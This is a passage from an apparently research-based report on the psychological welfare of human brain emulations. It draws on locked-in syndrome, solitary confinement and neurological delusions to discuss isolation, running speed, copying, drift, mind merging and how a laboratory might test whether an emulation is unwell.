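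These effects were mild, and the participants knew they would be out within half an hour. They could also still feel their weight, their breathing and the chair, all of which the teacher would lose if her body simulator stopped. Longer experiments in the 1950s and 1960s came closer to that complete loss of sensation, and Daniel and colleagues say that prolonged deprivation produced psychotic-like experiences in many, if not all, of the participants. An emulation with no input would probably develop serious psychological problems within a day or so of subjective time.

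This is a reason to give the emulation some sensory input, though Hanson thought in 1994 that very little might be enough. He wrote that uploads with even crude fingers and eyes or ears might find life worth living and do useful work, such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

### People who can hardly move

The best evidence for Hanson's optimism comes from locked-in syndrome. In this condition, damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves a person fully conscious but unable to speak or move much more than the eyes.

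For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 of them answered enough questions for the analysis. All 65 had been locked in for more than a year, half of them for eight years or longer. They rated their lives on a scale from −5 (the worst period they had ever known) to +5 (the best period before their illness). The researchers counted the 47 who gave a rating of zero or higher as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

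72 per cent were happy, but the missing patients might have changed that figure a good deal. The 26 who replied but left out important answers were in more pain than the rest, and the 77 who never replied may have been the unhappiest. Even if all of these patients were miserable, the 47 happy ones would still make up 28 per cent of everyone the researchers contacted. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mind almost certainly collapses when it loses the use of its body.

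Patients who scored as happy on this scale didn't always have a strong wish to go on living. Only half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Bruno and colleagues thought these patients might have adapted by changing what they wanted from life, but also noted that unhappy patients may die sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed patients twice, six years apart, which helps to separate these explanations. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 per cent of the 39 patients in the follow-up reported a stable or improved quality of life. But the first survey had included 67 people, so many were missing from the second.

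Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in patients in Poland who had ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the neurons controlling movement. Most answered by blinking or looking at letters on a screen. Eleven rated their lives above zero and eight below, and 26 per cent were clinically depressed. The five patients who had no physical function left all rated their lives above zero. Carers, most of them partners, thought the patients were more depressed than the patients reported.

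Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, found the same gap between patients and carers across 13 studies. If people who live with a patient misjudge that patient's mood, we should be even less confident in predictions about an emulation's mood. But Yoshiki and colleagues also report that between 27 and 68 per cent of patients, depending on the study, had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia.

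Locked-in patients can still see, hear and feel, whereas the teacher might move freely through a world she can barely smell or touch. The patients' brains also still receive hormones and signals from the heart and gut, which a body simulator might imitate badly. Patients have usually kept some contact with other people, too. In the French survey, 64 per cent had a spouse or partner and 55 per cent had recovered some speech. Those who had recovered no speech were more likely to be unhappy.

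### Nobody else like her

The teacher might well have less company than the patients. A laboratory's first emulation would have no other emulations to talk to, and it would be alone at night after the staff went home.

Most of what researchers know about severe isolation comes from prisons. In *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020) combined five studies of 4,517 prisoners. Some had been in solitary confinement, which usually means spending at least 22 hours a day in a cell with almost no social contact. The isolated prisoners' psychological symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse than those of other prisoners, which means the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the others.

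The evidence on psychosis is less consistent. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier meta-analyses. Luigi and colleagues covered all kinds of solitary confinement and found that psychotic symptoms were 0.35 standard deviations worse. The other meta-analysis covered only isolation for administrative reasons and found no effect on psychosis.

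The difference is much larger for self-harm. In a study of 134,188 people in New York's jails, the odds of self-harm were about ten times as high among those who had been in disciplinary confinement. Giguère and colleagues rate this study as high-quality evidence. Another study, of 229,274 people, found that prisoners who had been in solitary confinement were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year of release.

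Isolation can't account for all of this, because prisons are more likely to isolate people who are already mentally ill. Giguère and colleagues put their odds of disciplinary confinement at 1.23 times those of other prisoners. Studies that followed prisoners over time also had mixed results. Isolated prisoners improved over two months in one study, but in another they stayed depressed and anxious over three months while other prisoners got better.

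Prisoners in solitary confinement also face punishment, fear and often hostile guards, whereas the staff of the teacher's laboratory would presumably want her to be comfortable. They could talk to her all day and play duets with her. With that much company, she might have little in common with such a prisoner, provided she thought at the same speed as the staff.

### An hour that lasts six weeks

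A program can run faster or slower than the brain it copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, an hour in the laboratory would last almost 42 days for the emulation, and a ten-hour night would last 417 days.

The first human emulation would probably be slow. Lu and colleagues' brain-sized simulation ran roughly 100 times slower than real time, so the table includes that speed as well as Hanson's.

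| Time outside | For an emulation 1,000 times faster | For an emulation 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| A three-second sentence | 50 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| One hour | 42 days | 36 seconds |
| A ten-hour night | 417 days | 6 minutes |
| One week | 19 years | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| One year | 1,000 years | Less than 4 days |

At the faster speed, ordinary conversation would be impossible. If the teacher's daughter visited for ten minutes, the visit would last a week for the teacher, who would wait about three minutes for each syllable. The teacher would also lose live music. The A that orchestras tune to vibrates 440 times a second, but at her speed it would seem to vibrate less than once every two seconds, far too slowly to hear as a note. A robot body of normal size would seem almost paralysed to her.

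Written messages would work better. Even if the daughter replied in an hour, the teacher would experience a six-week wait. People have kept friendships alive through post that slow, but they also had neighbours to talk to while they waited.

The laboratory could avoid most of this by running her at normal speed whenever she had visitors and pausing her when everyone went home. A pause would not feel long to her, because she would experience nothing during it. High speed is therefore mainly a danger when somebody has a reason to use it, such as getting more work or quicker results. If a team ran the teacher fast overnight to check a new setting for side effects that develop slowly, she would experience more than a year alone, and the team might mistake the effects of isolation for those of the setting.

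Other emulations running at the same speed would be good company. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and he calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality if their hardware was no more than 15 kilometres apart. (Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second.) The first emulation would benefit less from such company than members of a large population would.

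If the teacher ran 100 times slower than normal, she would have different losses. To give her an hour's company, her daughter would have to stay for more than four days, and the laboratory would have to slow down everything the daughter said. After what felt to the teacher like three months, her daughter would be 25 years older. Even if the teacher were perfectly comfortable, she would face many bereavements within a few months, and within a year everyone she had ever known would be dead.

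### Waking up as a copy

People may want emulation because they fear dying, but Linssen and Lemmens doubt it would cure the fear. Backups would make death a matter of degree, since an emulation restored from last month's backup would lose only a month. But an emulation would know that hardware can still fail and people can still destroy data. News of a war or a computer virus might frighten it even if the risk were small, much as terrorism frightens people now. Linssen and Lemmens also cite the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who argued that someone with 900 years to lose would find a fatal accident even more absurd and threatening than someone with 90.

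This is plausible, but humans already know for certain that they will die, and most of them stay sane. Backups ought to improve the teacher's position in this respect. Her situation would be new in that other people could switch her off at any moment.

Patients on ventilators come closest to that position. Seventeen of the 19 Polish patients with ALS were on invasive ventilation, through a tube in the windpipe, and all 17 would choose it again. People can evidently bear living from hour to hour on a machine. But Polish law provided no way to withdraw ventilation once it had started, so those patients had little reason to fear that somebody would turn it off. The teacher would need a similar guarantee and might not believe it.

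The teacher would also have trouble checking what was real. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, and to suspect a test whenever something unusual happens. He thinks this would make them loyal. He also wrote in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence, and that uploads might become somewhat paranoid about theft. It is usually a sign of illness when someone believes that strangers can alter her thoughts and that her surroundings may be fake. The teacher could be right to believe both, but years of justified suspicion might still wear her down.

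Duplication would cause a different kind of loss. In one of Hanson's early examples, an upload who agrees to be copied keeps her spouse, job and possessions, while the copy, who remembers the marriage just as well, starts from scratch. If the laboratory ran two copies of the teacher, and her daughter visited only one of them, the other would lose a daughter who was still alive.

Hanson expects most emulations to be short-lived copies that do one task and then end, and he thinks they would regard this as forgetting part of their lives, not as dying. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his view that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss". The comparison with forgetting has some merit, because people readily accept sedatives that erase their memory of a medical procedure. But a sedated patient expects to wake up, whereas a copy near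 the end of its task can only expect that someone very like it will carry on. Some people would find that comforting and others would panic, whether or not deletion wrongs them.

Linssen and Lemmens offer only an anecdote as experimental evidence of how people feel about digital copies. Researchers told volunteers that a university would keep a virtual likeness of each of them in a "digital vault" for generations. When the volunteers learned that this was untrue, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. The reaction suggests that people can quickly become attached to the idea of a copy that outlives them. However, some of the anger may have been at being deceived, and none of the volunteers had to live as a copy.

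### Would only contented people be copied?

Hanson's picture of emulated life is far more cheerful than Dourado's. In *The Age of Em*, emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, but they need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and they spend their free time in comfortable, beautiful virtual worlds. Most of the wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive humans, who tend to be agreeable, conscientious and not neurotic. Few employers would pay for another copy of someone who had a breakdown in virtual reality.

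Good virtual surroundings would solve much of the problem of a crude body, but they would help less with speed, lost relatives or the off switch. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations would keep human desires that no longer serve any function, and the surroundings would have to satisfy those too. An emulation might enjoy a virtual meal it didn't need, but the teacher probably wouldn't be happy with a virtual daughter.

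Selection could make a large population of emulations much more resilient. But it works by trying many people and copying those who do well, and the first emulation would not have been selected this way. If one person in ten copes happily with being an emulation, laboratories would need to scan about ten people to find one, and the other nine would live through failing to cope. The earliest emulations, which are this report's main concern, would therefore have had their bad experiences before selection made emulations as cheerful as Hanson expects.

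A laboratory could screen out volunteers who are prone to hallucinations, since that trait best predicted a strong reaction to sensory deprivation. It could also prefer people who have coped well with disability or long periods alone. But a test that predicts how someone will react to 25 minutes of darkness may be a poor guide to how they will feel after years as a copy. The volunteers might also be unrepresentative, because the first scans would destroy the brain, and people who agree to that may be dying or unusually fond of risk.

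Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, raised a different objection in Econlib (2016), asking why employers would not just copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. People who never complain may not be content, and selecting for them could produce a large population of emulations whose distress nobody notices.

Hanson and Caplan then argued about whether miserable workers can be productive. Hanson argues that emulations would live well partly because productive people are happier. He says that threats of pain improve only the most routine physical work, and that nobody would try to motivate the world's best workers with torture. In his reply on Econlib, Caplan points out that the research on motivation mostly concerns workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while in fear of their lives. Caplan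 adds that employers would know exactly how much each copy could produce, which would make threats more effective.

Caplan needs only to show that frightened people can do excellent work, and his one strong example is enough for that, even though Hanson is right that slave labour has usually been unproductive. The link between productivity and happiness comes from people who can leave a job that makes them miserable, which an emulation might be unable to do.

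Caplan claims that emulations would start out as slaves. Hanson's best answer, given in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would be destructive, so people would not volunteer unless they expected decent treatment. This is a fair account of why a laboratory would make promises. But the teacher would have to rely on those promises after her death, when she could no longer refuse the scan and the laboratory might have new managers or no money.

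Work is also a poor guide to well-being when people do little of it. Only 21 per cent of the French locked-in patients spent most of the day on activities they considered important, yet 72 per cent were happy. A laboratory would learn more about how the teacher was coping by asking her than by counting the lessons she gave.

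## Could an emulation come to have mental states that no human could hold?

Asking the music teacher how she feels works only if she notices what is wrong and can describe it in words the staff understand. She might be in two contradictory mental states without noticing, or in a state that no human has ever been in. Writers on emulation have discussed several ways a state new to humans could arise, but they say very little about unnoticed contradictions, for which the best evidence comes from neurology.

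### Contradictions inside one mind

Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds* that people already have many conflicting preferences, and someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake isn't ill. An early emulation could have a less familiar kind of conflict because its parts would come from different places. The teacher's memories would come from her own scan, her body from a stock model, and many of her cells' settings from other people.

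Each part of an emulation might be fine by itself and still conflict with the others. Suppose an emulated woman remembers a left hand that could stretch ten white keys on the piano, but her simulated hand stretches eight. She remembers her knuckles aching, but now they never do. She also correctly believes that she is in a computer, though to all her senses she is in a small room with a piano.

Some stroke patients live with a similar mismatch. In somatoparaphrenia, which usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, a person insists that their left arm or leg belongs to somebody else, often a doctor or a relative. In Cotard's delusion, people believe that they are dead or that parts of their body don't exist. *Cotard delusion after brain injury* (Young et al., 1992) describes a man who became convinced that he had died after a motorcycle accident. When his mother took him to South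 Africa, he saw the heat as proof that he was in hell.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga produced a milder example in the laboratory. He tested a "split-brain" patient, in whom a surgeon had cut the fibres between the two hemispheres to control epilepsy. Gazzaniga showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient replied that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

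None of these people complained of a contradiction. They explained it away, and they believed their explanations. So if the teacher's body signals clashed with her memories, she might never report a clash and just say that someone had given her another woman's hands.

A strange signal probably isn't enough to cause a delusion, though. Some people with frontal lobe damage lose their normal emotional response to familiar faces but never conclude that their relatives are impostors. The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues argue that a delusion needs a second fault, one that stops the person from rejecting a bad explanation. If they are right, the teacher could live with an ill-fitting hand as long as her judgement was sound, but an early emulation could easily have both faults.

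Correcting the signals might help quickly. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Mirror-view reverses somatoparaphrenia*, found that patients who disowned an arm when looking directly at it accepted it as theirs when they saw it in a mirror. The delusion returned when they looked directly at the arm again. Engineers could alter what the teacher saw and felt as often as they liked.

Her situation would also make some delusions hard to tell from facts. A Cotard patient who says that she died and has no stomach is wrong, but the teacher would be right to say both. She would also be right to say that someone else had made her hands. The difference between her and the patient would lie in how she reasoned about these facts, for instance whether she thought that having no stomach meant she could never enjoy a meal again.

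These conflicts are distressing, but humans have them too. In an emulation, they would arise mostly from ignorance of how the brain combines memory with signals from the body. A laboratory that understood this could adjust the parts to fit one another, though some mismatches might remain, since even a perfect copy would remember a different body.

### Training a network to fill the gaps

A laboratory that can't measure part of a brain can train a neural network to perform that part's function, and this has already worked in the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, leaving the properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified. They then obtained values for those properties by training the model to detect motion. The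 model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Much of that result depended on the wiring. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, one wiring diagram allows many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small share of the neurons can show which one is right. The teacher's laboratory would have no such recordings unless it had made them while she was alive.

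The writer Gwern Branwen proposes going much further in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (an AUNN is a type of neural network). He would divide the brain into regions and train a network to imitate each one. Where nobody knew how the regions connected, training would try connections until the whole produced the right brain waves, scan results, or even scores on IQ and personality tests. The networks would fill the gaps until better data let engineers replace them with realistic models.

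*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay that appears to be by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes what could go wrong with such a copy. The essay is mainly about partial emulations speeding up AI, but the argument about gap-filling does not depend on whether they do.

Benson-Tilsen starts with slow processes like the ones Byrnes describes, including changes in the shape of a cell's branches. Learning depends on these processes, but a team could copy only the fast electrical signals. The emulation might then behave like the original for 30 seconds, but it couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories. This condition would be terrible but recognisable, since some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories either.

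The alternative is to train a substitute for the missing processes. Training selects for whatever works, and Benson-Tilsen argues that a learning rule that works is much easier to find than the one humans use. The copy would again seem human for 30 seconds. But it would learn in a slightly non-human way, and the resulting changes would build up into what he calls "a gradually more alien general intelligence".

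The 30 seconds is an illustration, not a measurement, but simple arithmetic shows why a tiny difference in the rule could matter. Suppose that in each waking half-minute the substitute moves the teacher's personality off course by a millionth of the difference between her and her sister. A year has about 700,000 waking half-minutes. If the shifts went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and after a year she would have moved less than a thousandth of the way. If they all went in the same direction, she would have moved 70 per cent of the way. A wrong learning rule is more like the second case, because the same rule would be at work in every cell all day. (Drift from mismeasured neurons, by contrast, can happen even when the rules are right.)

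This probably overstates the danger for anything that feedback from the world can correct. Two very different learning rules will both arrive at the right fingering for a scale, because wrong notes sound wrong. A slow change in what the teacher finds funny, frightening or worth doing gets much less correction. Drift should therefore show up in her attachments before it shows up in her skills, and staff who judged her progress by her piano playing could miss it.

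A commenter on the essay gives another reason to worry about drives in particular. The commenter thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, while innate drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries, so a team in a hurry would have the most gaps to fill in the drives.

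### The case for matching behaviour

Not everyone thinks a trained copy is second best. At a 2023 workshop, a group that included Branwen and the AI researcher Jacob Cannell presented a plan to upload a mouse without fully understanding its brain. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023) proposes recording the animal's whole life on video and audio, then training a network to control a virtual twin until the twin does what the mouse did.

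One member of the group, probably Cannell, defended the idea in a comment on Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He agreed with Byrnes that a model built from every cellular detail would be far too complex and expensive. But he argued that a system's behaviour carries information about how it works, so a network that learns to reproduce enough of the behaviour will also recover some of the structure. He thinks networks trained on captioned pictures have already absorbed part of the human visual system this way, without being told where the receptors were. Once the mouse worked, a second network could learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan.

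Another commenter replied that, much like the diary model, a network trained on everything he had ever said would imitate him without thinking the way he does. He also doubted that anyone could check whether such a copy had missed something subtle.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, largely because they assume training records of different lengths. Benson-Tilsen's copy drifts because its training records stop at 30 seconds. The mouse group planned to record a lifetime, which would include the slow effects of learning, so a network that matched the whole record ought to have a learning rule close to the mouse's.

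Slow changes would be hard to learn because a lifetime contains few examples of them. In two years, a mouse lives through about two million half-minutes but only 24 months. Its recordings would provide plenty of evidence about how it reacts to a noise but very little about how a bad month changes it. Recording many mice would help. The laboratory could at best record the teacher's last few years, so it would have to learn about slow changes from other people.

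Branwen thinks filling gaps with data from other people is less of a problem than it sounds. Human brains develop from nearly identical genomes and learn about the same world, and he argues that personal identity survives huge changes to most of the brain, although damage to certain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, can destroy it. Some people do well after losing a hemisphere, which gives his view some support. A teacher given another woman's way of learning might become a different person, but she would still have a human mind. But his argument offers no such reassurance when the gap is filled with a rule that training produced because it scored well.

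This problem arises only because researchers don't know how human neurons learn. If they did, they could write the real learning rule into the program.

### Changing a mind on purpose

Researchers who understood how an emulation works could avoid that danger but create another. Byrnes points out that they could try giving it a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replace its innate human drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. He considers such experiments extraordinarily dangerous and expects people to try them if the methods become public.

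The emulation might also edit itself. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, says that a mind must understand its own architecture to know which changes are sensible, and that this may be hard for an upload if the brain is still poorly understood. But an upload could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, change each one differently and keep the best. This trial and error could replace understanding, though some of the failed copies might be very unwell. Sotala admits that some changes could cause long-term problems that tests miss.

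Some edits would produce experiences that no human has had. Sotala discusses an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. A blue cup looks blue in both daylight and yellow lamplight because vision picks out what stays the same. Similarly, two programs that do the same calculation in different ways would look the same to someone with a codic cortex. The teacher could not explain this experience to her daughter, just as she could not explain blue to someone born blind.

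Adding a sense may be one of the safer changes. Sotala and Valpola cite mice that gained a new kind of colour vision after researchers gave them the gene for an extra eye pigment, even though no mouse brain had evolved to use it. They also describe people who wear a display on the tongue that turns camera images into touch, and say that the sensation begins as a tickle but comes to feel like seeing. These brains learned to use the new signals, so an emulation whose plasticity worked should be able to do the same.

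Changes to motivation are riskier because they can remove the wish to undo them. Sotala's example is an upload that is distressed by its friends' deaths and gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. It would then have no reason to want the delusion fixed. He calls this wireheading, which means changing a mind so that its goals seem met when they aren't.

If the teacher ran slowly and outlived her daughter, an edit that made her believe her daughter was alive would be very tempting. Sotala suggests that a mind could try to prove mathematically that a change would leave its goals intact, or test the change on copies first. The proof would need an exact statement of the teacher's goals, which nobody could write. Tests on copies would be more practical, but a copy deluded by the edit would approve of it.

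### Joining two minds

Sotala and Valpola write mainly about merging two or more minds into one, which they call coalescence. They compare it to a split-brain operation in reverse. That operation cuts the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres. Joining two living brains would probably take at least millions of connections, while the brain implant they cite had 96 electrodes.

Emulations don't face this obstacle. If two people, Albert and Bob, are running on the same computer, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's may be no different from connecting two of Albert's. Making the connection useful is harder. Areas of the cortex have to learn what signals from other areas mean, so Albert's brain would at first receive Bob's signals as noise. Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for links to an artificial extension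 of the cortex.

Two directly joined brains would probably end up with a single stream of conscious thought, since the brain appears to support only one at a time. A suitably designed emulation might support several, all drawing on the same memories. No human could hold that state, with the possible exception of split-brain patients.

Sotala and Valpola follow Gazzaniga in treating a split-brain patient as two conscious minds. Later evidence is less clear. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report where an object appeared anywhere in their field of view, in words or with either hand, but couldn't say whether objects on opposite sides matched. Their perception had split, but apparently not their ability to respond. So one mind may not neatly become two when connections are cut, or two become one when connections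 are added.

The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006 and joined at the head, are the closest living example of connected minds. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, which relay signals from the senses. Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. The twins seem to share some sensations while keeping separate tastes and personalities, though most of the public evidence comes from their family and journalists, and there have been few controlled tests.

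That is closer to the proposal in William Hirstein's book *Mindmelding*, in which one person has an experience that belongs to another and the two remain separate people. Sotala contrasts it with coalescence in a review of the book. The twins' case suggests that this milder kind of joining can be bearable, but their brains grew up connected, and two adult emulations would not have that preparation.

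Merging could also cause conflict after it seemed to have succeeded. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that join because both want to promote communism, and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Shared preferences might also combine into new ones that nobody predicted. Sotala and Valpola say that nobody knows what kind of merging would produce a sane mind.

Copies of the same person might be easier to join, at least soon after they separate, because their neurons would still use much the same code. In the teacher's case, her daughter visits only one of the two copies. If the copies merged, the teacher would remember spending Sunday afternoon with her daughter and also spending it alone, waiting. She might think of herself as having been in two places if she understood what had happened. Otherwise, she might make up a story, as Gazzaniga's patient did, perhaps that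 one of the afternoons was a dream.

Joining minds would arguably be more common among engineers who knew what they were doing, but ignorance would make it go wrong more often. With emulations, someone could add a million connections without knowing what they meant.

### Strange is not the same as harmful

We can infer little about how bad a mental state feels from how foreign it is to humans. An emulation that feels starving and full at once is suffering from two ordinary sensations, while one that sees computer code as directly as colour has an experience unknown to any human and may be delighted with it. Even the partners of locked-in patients misjudge the patients' moods, so laboratory staff should be wary of assuming that a mind they can't imagine having must be miserable.

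The deluded upload, the teacher who believes her daughter is alive, is a harder case because she is happy. If only feelings matter, she has lost nothing. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that most people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, because they care about what is real as well as how it feels. On that view, the edit has damaged her life even though she is happy. The delusion also counts as a psychological malfunction, because the original person did not have it.

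Drift is even harder to judge. Suppose that after ten years the teacher has lost all interest in music and in her daughter, spends her days arranging long lists of numbers, and says truthfully that she has never been happier. Her daughter would grieve, and the woman who agreed to the scan would probably have been appalled. But people also change a great deal in ten years, often for reasons they didn't choose, and we don't call them damaged just because their younger selves would disapprove.

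Unlike a human, an emulation could meet her earlier self. The laboratory could start a copy saved in the first week, introduce her to the later version, and ask whether she minded the change. If she didn't, that would be good evidence that the change was strange but not harmful, while horror would be weaker evidence of harm, because people often dread conditions that they later live with happily.

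## How would anyone know that an emulation was unwell?

Comparing a later copy of the music teacher with an earlier one is only useful if the earlier copy was well. When the laboratory first switches her on, there is no earlier copy, so the staff need another way to tell whether she is well. They would probably begin with checks that take minutes and don't need her cooperation, and end with months of observation.

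### Comparing her with recordings of the living brain

The scan destroys the teacher's brain, so the laboratory has to record its activity before she dies. Zanichelli and colleagues say that EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, can run for days, and that the most intensive studies have collected 200 hours of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, from a single person. But EEG blurs together the activity of millions of neurons. Even a sharp MRI image averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre, and the signal is so slow that more than 20 spoken words can influence one image.

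The staff could calculate what EEG the emulated neurons would produce and compare it with recordings from the original brain. The match won't be perfect, because a living brain never responds exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any difference smaller than the brain's own variation between trials. If the teacher had listened to the same sonata on ten mornings, her emulation's response should differ from those ten recordings no more than they differ from one another. This works only for things she did repeatedly while someone was recording. If nobody recorded her while she was frightened or grieving, the staff can never find out what her brain did then.

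Researchers who model the brains of young zebrafish have a standard test of this kind, ZAPBench. A model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Nobody has anything comparable for a human brain, and a model that predicts half a minute well could still go badly wrong over a month.

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) give the most detailed proposal for testing a human emulation. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's, and would measure it in both the network's activity and the person's behaviour. For the network, they suggest comparing how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly neurons fire in step, and how the network responds to a stimulus.

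These measures can reveal errors caused by the computation rather than the scan. A program calculates a brain's activity in short time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire in sync when they shouldn't. The effect fades as the steps get shorter, so staff can check for it by rerunning the model with steps half as long, although this doubles the computation.

A second simulator can also catch programming mistakes. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (Gutzen, von Papen et al., 2018) calls for checking simulators against one another as well as against experimental data. But *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (Trensch, Gutzen et al., 2018) points out that repeating incorrect methods will accurately reproduce an incorrect result. If the laboratory has misjudged the teacher's dopamine receptors, both simulators will give the same wrong answer.

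Comparing normal activity also misses faults that appear only under stress, like those in the heated crab circuits. The staff should therefore disturb the emulation as well as watch it. For example, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a rhythmic circuit shifts its timing, which reveals how strong its connections are. But nobody could have injected current throughout the teacher's living brain to learn how her emulation should respond.

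### Reflexes, perception and puzzles

Next the staff might check whether her eyes follow a moving light, she startles at a bang, and she can tell a violin from a viola. These simple tests would quickly reveal a blind or deaf emulation. They are less good at locating the fault, because a problem in either the brain model or the simulated eyelid could cause a missing blink.

Passing them also shows very little about the mind. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes patients who open their eyes, yawn, grimace and cry but show no sign of being aware of their surroundings. Many doctors regard the grimacing and crying as reflexes.

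If the teacher can talk, the staff can choose from many ordinary psychological tests. Linssen and Koene suggest having her watch a series of letters and say when one matches the letter shown a few steps earlier, sort cards by a rule that keeps changing, or name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They also suggest asking about her past and testing her particular skills, which for her would mean playing the piano.

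The emulation's test results should match the original's, even where those were poor. If the living teacher was dyslexic, her emulation should be too. It is therefore essential to test her before she dies, preferably several times, because people's scores vary from day to day.

A large set of tests will also produce false alarms. If a healthy copy has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. The staff could avoid most false alarms by repeating any failed test, but they would have to decide in advance how many failures count as a sign of illness. Otherwise they could explain away whatever they found.

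Linssen and Koene note that scientists haven't agreed on a set of tests for an emulation or on the pass marks, and that even a comprehensive set would be "necessary, but not sufficient". They want a legal and ethical framework that recommends a minimum set of standardised tests, and they suggest that rules on minimum fidelity could work like human rights laws for emulations. They also want it to be clear who is liable if a copy turns out to be defective.

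Their examples include a questionnaire about mystical experiences but no standard scale for depression or psychosis. The scales used to record the effects of ketamine in healthy volunteers would be an obvious addition. An interview with a psychiatrist might also reveal delusions or despair in someone who did well on every puzzle.

Linssen and Koene also recommend testing soon after the upload, because leaving a biological body could itself change someone's personality and goals. Early testing is a sensible way to find errors in the copy, but it would miss anything that developed later, so a team should treat the first results as a baseline and keep testing.

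Even a clear diagnosis wouldn't prove that the copying had gone wrong. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that a faithful copy of a human brain must inherit the human tendency to mental illness, on top of any flaws its builders introduce. According to a figure they cite, 21 per cent of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020. If the teacher's emulation became depressed in its eighth month, the teacher herself might well have become depressed had she lived. Severe depression within minutes of start-up in a woman who had been cheerful the day before her death would be much more suspicious.

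### Patients who don't know that anything is wrong

A psychiatrist's interview depends heavily on what the patient reports, and some patients with severe disabilities sincerely report that they have none. Neurologists call this anosognosia. Some people paralysed on one side insist that they can stand, walk and climb stairs. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, they may keep denying the paralysis after trying to move and failing, or say that they did move. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) notes that some claim to have clapped their hands. Other patients are unaware that they are blind or have lost their memory.

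Anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own impairment, is common after a stroke. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies that found it in 33 to 58 per cent of stroke patients with impaired movement, and others that found it in 20 to 44 per cent, depending on how long ago the injury had happened. It often passes within three months, but it might be permanent in an emulation that couldn't reorganise itself.

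Paralysis is at least easy for other people to see. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* compares it with neglect, in which a patient ignores everything on one side. The review found 15 sizeable studies of people unaware of their paralysis but only seven of people unaware of their neglect, probably because it is much harder to spot when what a patient says about neglect is untrue. A change in what the teacher cares about would be even harder to spot, because the staff can check whether she remembers a list of words but have no such test for whether she still loves her daughter.

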